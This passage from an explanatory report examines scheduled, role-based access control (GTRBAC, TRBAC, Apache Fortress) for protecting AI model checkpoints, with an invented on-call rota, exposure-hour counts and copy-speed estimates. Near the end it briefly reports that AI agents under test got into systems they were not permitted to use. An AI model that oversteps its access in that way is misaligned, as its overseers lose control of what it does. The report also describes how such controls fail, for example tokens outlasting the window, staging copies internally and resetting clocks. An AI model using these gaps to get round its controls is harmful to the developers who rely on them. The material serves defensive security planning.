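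Ruth's dismissal shows a weakness in recurring rules. If an administrator only requests her removal from OnCall, line 2 assigns her again at the next tick. The administrator must also delete that line, and the system must end any checkpoint session that depended on her on-call role. If she were dismissed in week 3 and everybody forgot the policy, she could have up to 16 active hours in weeks 3, 5, 7 and 9. A forgotten one-hour grant expires within the hour, though an open cloud session may outlast it. To get another grant, she would have to persuade an approver. Under either arrangement, the developer should suspend her whole account first.

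The budget can also hurt the developer. Suppose Ruth spends three hours on a fault on Tuesday and starts on another at 03:10 on Friday. The week's four hours run out at 04:10, and nobody can read a checkpoint until Sunday begins, almost 44 hours later. An administrator has to edit line 8 to give her more time. A fixed-length limit switched on by a request each Sunday would be easier to lift, but it would disappear if the weekly request failed. Ruth can make the hours last by comparing two checkpoints in one session instead of two.

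### Counting person-hours

One way to compare the arrangements is to count the hours when people could have access. Authorised time is when someone holds what she needs to get in, and active time is when she has taken up the role and can read the files. The table gives the highest possible figures for the invented run, assuming each person has at most one session at a time.

| Arrangement | Authorised person-hours | Most active person-hours |
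|---|---|---|
| Standing access for ten engineers | 10 × 60 × 24 = 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Weekly on-call assignment with no other limit | 60 × 24 = 1,440 | 1,440 |
| GTRBAC policy as first written | Up to 14,400 | 9 × 4 = 36 |
| Corrected GTRBAC policy | 1,440 | 36 |
| Twelve grants of eight hours | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 |
| Twelve grants of one hour | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 |

Both arrangements achieve the first big reduction, from 14,400 to 1,440, through the rota alone. The ceiling is 36 hours because the 60 days overlap nine calendar weeks. If the run had started on a Thursday, Friday or Saturday, it would have overlapped ten, and the ceiling would have been 40 hours.

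The policy's 36 hours are a limit on use, and Ruth or Daniel may use them at any moment in the 1,440 hours when one of them is on call, so comparing them directly with the 96 hours of the longer grants would be misleading. Suppose a thief takes over the account of whoever is on call, at a random moment in the run. Under the corrected policy, the thief can get in immediately unless the week's hours are already used up. With eight-hour grants, the chance that the account holds a live grant at that moment is 96/1,440, or about 7%. With one-hour grants, it is less than 1%.

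The thief could also request a new grant, so these percentages depend on the approver. If the developer let on-call engineers activate the permission without approval, the thief could use the stolen account to get a grant at any hour, and the authorised time would effectively return to 1,440 hours. The grants would then be worse than the policy, because the thief could keep renewing them without reaching a weekly limit.

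The figure of twelve hours also assumes that every job takes an hour or less. Lablup's median manual recovery took 3.3 hours, but some of that was spent waiting for a person or reloading the checkpoint, so it overstates how long anyone needs to read files. If Ruth did need access for the full 3.3 hours, she would need four one-hour grants each time, or 48 in all. The policy would do worse, because the twelve repairs would need about 40 active hours, more than it allows for the whole run. At least one of the nine weeks would also contain two or more repairs, and two would need 6.6 hours from a weekly budget of four.

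Short grants can therefore expose the weights for less time than the schedule does, but nobody knows the total beforehand. Five eight-hour grants would authorise 40 hours, and a bad run with forty incidents would reach 320. Under the schedule, the developer can state on 2 January that people will read this run's checkpoints for at most 36 hours, provided that nobody changes the policy. That commitment might be useful to an outside auditor, or to a security team that wants an alarm when use approaches the limit.

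Neither way of counting measures how much somebody can copy, and an hour may be enough to take everything.

### What automation can copy

A developer that already issues expiring grants could add most of the policy's features with scripts instead of a formal model, though it would lose some precision.

| Feature | With GTRBAC | With grants and a script |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating weeks | A recurring assignment | The script changes who may request access |
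| Checkpoint access only for someone using the on-call role | An activation-time hierarchy | The script checks the requester's status, and revokes the grant when she signs out |
| One hour at a time | An activation limit | A standard setting |
| Four hours a week | A limit on total active time | The script adds up the week's grants before it allows another |
| End of access on removal | Part of the model's definition | Depends on the product and the open session |
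| One definite outcome for any set of requests | Guaranteed by the safeness check | Depends on how carefully somebody wrote and tested the script |
| A reason and an approver for each use | Not in the model | Standard settings |

The weekly budget is the hardest of these to copy well. A script that adds up grants counts authorised hours, so an eight-hour grant that Ruth used for twenty minutes would exceed the whole week's allowance. The script can credit her for unused time, but only if she remembers to end the grant. It must also handle requests one at a time. If Ruth and a colleague each asked for the last hour at the same moment, two copies of the script might both find an hour left and approve both requests. GTRBAC evaluates such requests together and refuses one.

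As the developer adds scripts, it also rebuilds something like GTRBAC's triggers in ordinary code. One script might revoke the checkpoint grant when the on-call engineer signs out, and another might page a new engineer and create a grant when a repair loses its access. Together they could revoke and reissue the same permission repeatedly, and GTRBAC's safeness check can't be applied to ordinary scripts to detect the loop. GTRBAC's advantage here grows with the number of rules that depend on one another. It is small in the invented run because the corrected policy has no triggers left.

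In this case, GTRBAC therefore mainly contributes a limit on active time, along with precise rules for who gets access and when a session ends. It does not supply a second person's judgement. A developer could add a separate approval program that sends GTRBAC a request to open CheckpointReader after each approval, but the reason and the decision would exist only in that program. Each approved opening would in practice be a grant.

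A request can also be narrower than a role. The cluster that Lablup studied saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and a role like CheckpointReader gives access to every one that the developer has kept. Ruth usually needs two. If she names them in her request and the storage system can limit a grant to particular files, the approver can give her access to only those two.

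## What do scheduled roles cost, and what do they leave unprotected?

The policy for the invented training run took eight lines to schedule two on-call engineers, and its first version let all ten engineers read the checkpoints. A developer that schedules roles has to write and maintain such rules and find software that can enforce them. The rules limit when people can reach the weights, but this may do little against a thief who needs only a few minutes.

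### Does GTRBAC need so many kinds of rule?

GTRBAC has sixteen kinds of standing rule. Six set timetables or fixed lengths for roles, user assignments and permission assignments, and eight limit activations. The other two are triggers and the events that switch constraints on and off. An administrator has to learn the differences between them, and even the model's designers have confused two. A formula in Joshi's thesis caps the total number of activations instead of the number at once. *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part II* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2003) contains the same mistake in its hospital policy.

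Half of the sixteen kinds are unnecessary, as Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor (2005) prove in *An Analysis of Expressiveness and Design Issues*. They call two policies activity-equivalent if, for every user *u*, permission *p* and moment *t*, *u* can get *p* at *t* under one policy exactly when *u* can get it under the other. Every GTRBAC policy has an equivalent that uses only permanent assignments and these rules:

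- timetables and fixed lengths for role enabling
- activation limits on whole roles
- triggers
- events that switch constraints on and off

The proof replaces each timed assignment with a new role. Suppose Ruth may use the OnCall role only in odd weeks. The administrator creates a role for her alone, opens it only in odd weeks, assigns her to it permanently and makes it senior to OnCall. She can then use OnCall only while her own role is open.

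The unnecessary kinds can still save work. In one of the paper's examples, five doctors share the day doctor role but work on different days. The administrator can write their hours in three ways:

| Method | Timed rules | New roles | Links between roles | Permanent assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timed assignment for each doctor | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A timed role for each doctor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
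| A timed role for each block of days | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The last method divides the week into blocks, so that the same doctors work throughout each block. The blocks are Sunday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and Saturday. Each doctor receives the roles for the blocks they work.

The number of blocks can grow quickly because *n* people can form 2ⁿ − 1 different groups, and each group may have its own hours. Ten engineers could need up to 1,023 roles and 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 assignments. A weekly timetable in whole hours has at most 168 blocks, one for each hour of the week, but that would still be far too many roles for one job. If a hundred doctors all work the same hours, however, one timed role and a hundred permanent assignments replace a hundred timed assignments. The software then has less to do, because for a permanent assignment it only checks whether the user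 is on the list.

Joshi and colleagues advise administrators to schedule the role itself when many people share the same hours, and to schedule each person's assignment to the role when their hours differ. They likewise recommend putting a common activation limit on the role, and using individual limits when users' needs vary widely or change every week.

They also warn against replacing a fixed-length assignment with a time limit on the role, because another event usually triggers the assignment. In their example, the owner, Smith, lets an employee, John, work up to four hours at the weekend, but only when Smith is working too. A trigger assigns John to the employee role when Smith activates the manager role. If the administrator instead limits the employee role to four hours, the policy no longer ties John's access to Smith's presence.

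This analysis counts rules, roles and links but includes no test with administrators, so the claim that the full set is more convenient rests on those counts and the researchers' judgement. The advice is sensible for an on-call rota, since the engineers need the same role in different weeks. But it also favours timed assignments, the part of GTRBAC that most resembles time-bound grants.

### Can a program work out the roles?

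An organization that already has many individual permissions with time limits might not have to design roles by hand. *Mining Hierarchical Temporal Roles with Multiple Metrics*, by Stoller and Bui, describes a program that derives them from a list of who holds which permission and when. Suppose a user holds one permission from 10:00 to 17:00, another from 10:00 to noon and a third from noon to 17:00. The program creates a morning role with the first two permissions and an afternoon role with the first and third, whereas a simpler method would create three roles.

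The program begins with many candidate roles, some of which contain only what two other candidates have in common. It merges candidates where it can, arranges them in a hierarchy and deletes those that add little. Finding the best set of roles is NP-complete, so the program produces a good set that may not be the best.

Stoller and Bui tested the program on seven real access lists from HP. The lists had no time limits, so they derived ordinary roles from each list and gave the roles random timetables. They broke the result down into individual timed permissions and checked how well the program could rebuild the roles. One set of timetables used simple daily hours. The other, which they applied to six of the lists, imitated hospital shifts over four weeks, after discussions with the director of timekeeping at Stony Brook University Hospital.

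The two main measures are size and mismatch, and a lower score is better on both. Size adds up the roles, assignments, links and parts of timetables. Mismatch measures how far the members of each role differ from the best available description of them, such as "level 2 or 3 in the computer science department".

| Result, compared with the original roles | Daily hours | Hospital shifts |
|---|---|---|
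| Average size | 0.5% larger | 19% larger |
| Range of sizes | 2% smaller to 5% larger | 0.3% to 76% larger |
| Average mismatch | 19% lower | 20% lower |
| Average running time for the slowest list | 49 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes |

With daily hours, the program recovered nearly all the structure. Its worst result for hospital shifts came from one of the two lists for which the researchers had restricted the search to save time. When the only goal was to minimize the number of roles, an earlier program by other researchers produced 34% more roles than this one.

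The test was favourable in one respect, because the researchers had built every set of timed permissions from a tidy set of roles. In a real company, people add exceptions over many years without a plan, so there may be less structure to find.

The program also keeps existing mistakes because, with the settings in these tests, the new roles give everyone exactly the same permissions at the same times as before. If an engineer has left the training team but can still read checkpoints on weekdays, she will keep that access under the new roles. Somebody has to review the old permissions first. People also have to understand the new roles. Stoller and Bui quote researchers at HP who found customers "unwilling to deploy roles that they can't understand".

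A developer that wants one or two scheduled roles for access to weights can write them by hand. Deriving roles from old permissions makes more sense for a company that has thousands of them.

### Can ordinary software run the rules?

Bertino and colleagues built their TRBAC prototype on an Oracle database and translated each role trigger into a database trigger, a small program that runs when a table changes. Administrators had no way to tell Oracle which of these programs to run first. The paper's Example 6.2 shows why the order matters:

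1. enable R1 → enable R2
2. enable R0 → disable R1

Suppose somebody asks to open R0 and R1 at the same moment, with the same priority as the triggers. Under TRBAC's rules, the second trigger blocks R1, so only R0 opens. But if the database runs the first trigger before the second, R2 also opens in response to the request for R1, even though R1 never opens.

To avoid this, the prototype requires all triggers to have the same priority, and any trigger without a delay to change the role's current status. A trigger that disables R1, for example, must also test that R1 is enabled. Two triggers can then never produce opposite events for the same role at the same moment, so their order no longer matters.

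The restriction can change what a policy does. If all three roles in the example are closed at the start, the restricted version of the second trigger doesn't fire, because R1 is not yet open. So R1 opens, the first trigger fires, and the users get all three roles instead of one. An administrator who wrote the second trigger to keep R0 and R1 from being open at the same time would find both open.

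The limitation comes from the database, though, and other software could implement the full model. Bertino and colleagues point out that for any policy that passes the safeness check, a program can quickly work out a correct order for the triggers. The SQL standard of the time gave some control by running triggers in the order they were created, but adding one might mean deleting and recreating many others. A developer could instead write its own access service that evaluates the triggers properly, but it would have to maintain that service and protect it as carefully as the weights.

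*X-GTRBAC* (Bhatti, Ghafoor and colleagues, 2005) took the second route for GTRBAC. Its system is a Java program that reads its policy from files in XML, a standard text format for exchanging data between programs. An administrator writes five kinds of file for users, roles, permissions and the two types of assignment, and four more for user credentials, separation of duty, time limits and triggers. The program checks that every user, role and permission named in one file exists in another, which catches misspelled names but not badly designed rules.

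Their example is a manufacturer whose projects take seven weeks. The design manager's role opens in the first week of each quarter and allows one user at a time. The product engineer's role opens in the fifth week, and only if two other roles are enabled. At the start of the eighth week, a trigger ends all use of the roles. When the researchers loaded the policy, the program denied one employee the purchasing role because he worked in the wrong region, and stopped another from holding the purchasing and marketing roles together.

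The example shows that software can enforce a GTRBAC policy with several roles that depend on one another. But the example has only a handful of users, and Bhatti and colleagues give no running times in their account of the implementation. They also acknowledge that administering such policies centrally can become very complex in a large enterprise.

### Which products have timetables?

Simple timetables are common in commercial software. Stoller and Bui list products that combine groups or roles with some form of recurring time limit, including directory servers from Oracle and Red Hat, the Axiomatics Policy Server and many network routers. Some products are less precise than the formal models. According to a Broadcom product manual, access windows can start and end only on the hour or half-hour.

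Apache Fortress, a free access control system, comes closer to the temporal models. According to Apache's overview, it follows the American RBAC standard and lets administrators set times and dates for both users and roles. Symas, a company that promotes Fortress, describes checks on date, time, day of the week, lockout periods and user inactivity. These checks cover forgotten sessions, but they don't include triggers or a weekly budget of active hours.

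Fortress checks a role's limits on every call but checks a user's own limits only when the user starts a session. If Ruth's hours end at 09:00 and she logged in at 08:55, her personal limit won't cut off her access. The developer would have to put the 09:00 limit on the role as well.

None of this shows how many organizations use scheduled roles. Neither Apache's overview nor Stoller and Bui's list gives user numbers, and a product may offer timetables that few customers turn on.

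### Do all systems have sessions to limit?

GTRBAC's activation limits depend on the system tracking who is using a role. Many companies manage access from a central system that doesn't track this. Li, Byun and Bertino (2007), in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, describe products from IBM and others that store roles centrally and change accounts and groups on each database or server. Users log in to those machines directly, so the central system has no sessions. The ANSI standard included sessions in its compulsory core, so these products did not count as RBAC. Li and colleagues proposed making sessions optional.

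Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), in *RBAC Standard Rationale*, replied that sessions distinguish roles from ordinary groups. Without sessions, all of a user's roles are active all the time, which may give her more access than her current task needs. They argued that a central system can meet the standard in combination with the machines it manages, which do have sessions. They also accepted that a later version of the standard could recognize systems without sessions if enough people wanted it.

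Both sides agree that some useful systems lack sessions, and this matters more for GTRBAC than for the basic standard. A central system that only changes group membership can start and end Ruth's access on schedule, but it can't count her active hours, limit the number of simultaneous users or end a session that runs too long. The developer would have to enforce those limits on the storage system itself. Without them, GTRBAC offers little more than a script that issues expiring grants.

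In their critique, Li and colleagues also asked that the standard allow systems in which each session has only one active role. They consider these safer because nobody can combine the permissions of two roles by accident. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered that administrators would then create large roles that cover whole jobs, or users would have to keep logging out and in. Such a system also couldn't enforce the strictest version of the on-call policy, which requires OnCall and CheckpointReader to be active in the same session.

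### How much can a thief copy in an hour?

Even a perfectly enforced schedule limits only when a theft can begin and how long it can last. The amount a thief can take also depends on the speed of the connection. For a model with *N* parameters of *b* bytes each and a connection of *r* bits per second, copying the weights takes

*t* = 8*Nb* / *r* seconds.

A trillion one-byte parameters take up one terabyte (TB). The table shows how fast that much data can leave the company. The last column is for the 36 active hours that the corrected GTRBAC policy allows over the whole run.

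| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Share copied in 1 hour | Share copied in 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | All | All |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 45% | All |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.5% | All |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 0.45% | 16% |

A one-hour limit on access does not stop a thief from copying the whole model at 10 Gbit/s, which takes only 13 minutes. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief could copy less than a twentieth of it in an hour. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore matters more than making access expire after an hour.

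Limits on transfer speed and access time work best together, since the most a thief can take is the speed multiplied by the time. To keep the loss below a tenth of the model, a developer that allows 36 active hours must hold outgoing traffic to about 6 Mbit/s. With twelve one-hour grants, it could allow about 18 Mbit/s, which leaves more room for legitimate traffic. These figures assume the thief copies the weights unchanged, but a thief who accepted a slightly worse model could compress them first.

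A traffic limit has to cover more than the storage system. Connections inside a training cluster must be fast, or saving a checkpoint would hold up the run. A thief could therefore use Ruth's hour to copy the weights to another machine on the internal network, then send them out slowly over the following weeks. The role would have closed by then, but the thief would no longer need it. The developer needs to limit outgoing traffic at all hours from every machine that could receive the weights, and stop people from saving them to a portable drive.

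Another remedy is to change what the role permits. Ruth usually wants to know where two checkpoints differ, so her role could let her run a program on the server that compares them and shows her the result, without letting her read the files. This would protect the weights even while her role is active, which a schedule can't do. An engineer may still need to examine the weights directly to repair an unusual fault, but engineers would need full access less often.

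### Can access outlast the window?

The calculation above assumes that access stops on time, but it may run over if the storage system relies on access tokens or long sessions. AWS sessions can last up to twelve hours, so an engineer who starts one just before a one-hour grant expires could have nearly thirteen hours of access in all. At 100 Mbit/s, that is enough to copy more than half of a one-terabyte model, compared with 4.5% in the intended hour.

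Under GTRBAC's definitions, every session ends when the role closes, but someone has to set up the storage system to enforce this. If the storage system accepts a token without checking with the access system that the role is still open, a GTRBAC policy has the same gap as an expiring grant. Someone who steals the token may not need Ruth's password.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the problem but make access less reliable. With five-minute tokens, access lasts at most five minutes too long, but an outage of more than five minutes in the service that issues them would cut off the engineers, and perhaps the training program as well. Checking at every request, as Fortress does for roles, prevents most of the excess access, but a long copy that counts as one request could still continue after access should have ended.

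Honest work also leaves some copies behind. An engineer may save part of a checkpoint on her workstation to examine it and forget to delete it after the repair, and closing her role doesn't remove the file. The developer could require her to work in a temporary area on the server that is erased when the role closes, and block copying out of it.

Every time limit also depends on a clock. If the access server's clock is an hour slow, Monday's handover happens an hour late, and Ruth keeps her access during Daniel's first hour. An attacker who can set the clock back could reopen yesterday's window or prolong a grant. People who hold a scheduled role should therefore not be able to change the clock, and the server should compare several time sources and raise an alarm if they differ.

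Changes between winter and summer time can make a role open at the wrong hour, even without an attacker. TRBAC's software can test for a nightly window by dividing the hour count by 24, which works only if every day has 24 hours. American clocks go forward on 14 March 2027, eleven days after the invented run ends. If the software kept counting in 24-hour days, a role meant to open at 21:00 would open at 22:00 until the autumn. A one-hour grant avoids this error if the system measures elapsed time.

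### Do schedules work for AI agents?

In both temporal models, the user can be an autonomous agent, and AI developers now run many agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 were running at once on its main internal platform. Agents work at all hours, so a schedule restricts them less than it restricts people. An agent whose role is enabled from 09:00 to 13:00 can wait until morning and do a great deal in four hours. The schedule's one remaining use is to confine sensitive work to times when staff are watching.

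Limits on duration and simultaneous use restrict agents more if they apply to the role as a whole rather than to each agent separately. If each of 30,000 agents may use a role for one hour a week, together they have 30,000 hours a week. An agent that can start other agents might also obtain a new allowance with each one. A rule that only two agents may use the role at once works for any number of agents, as long as the system can tell them apart. If they all share one account and session, the system would count them as a single user.

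If 1% of the agents, or 300, activated a role at the same time and shared its weekly limit of four active hours, they would use it up in 48 seconds. A system that updates its records once a minute would be too slow to divide that time sensibly. Agents should have a separate role from the on-call engineers, so that agents can't use up the hours Ruth needs for a repair.

GTRBAC could probably handle 30,000 agents. With one session per agent, 50 roles and 3,000 permissions, the formula for a single update gives 50 × 63,000 = 3,150,000. That is fourteen times the figure for the 1,000-user organization in the earlier example, but still manageable for a modern server.

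Large numbers of agents also weaken the main advantage of individually approved grants. If each agent made one request a day, approvers would receive about 21 a minute around the clock, too many for anyone to judge properly. The developer would have to approve most requests by rules written in advance, as TRBAC and GTRBAC already do. People could then concentrate on the few requests that involve weights.

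A role limits an agent only when the agent goes through the access system. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test got into systems they had no permission to use. If an agent finds a way around the access system, the developer has to rely on isolated machines and blocked network connections.

### How could a developer measure the benefit?

The research on both models measures running times and policy sizes, but not whether fewer thefts occur after an organization removes standing access. A single developer is unlikely to suffer enough thefts to find out by comparing one year with another.

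A security team could instead pick an on-call engineer's account at random moments and test whether a thief with that account could read a checkpoint, and how much data could leave before anyone noticed. Running the test before and after adding the time limits, with the same limits on outgoing traffic, would isolate the effect of the time limits. The team should also record how long engineers wait for access during real repairs and how often they use the emergency override.

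The team can also use the results to check whether people are working around the system. In the invented run, twelve eight-hour grants should give an on-call account live access about 7% of the time. If the team found live access in half of its tests, that would probably mean engineers were renewing grants they no longer needed.
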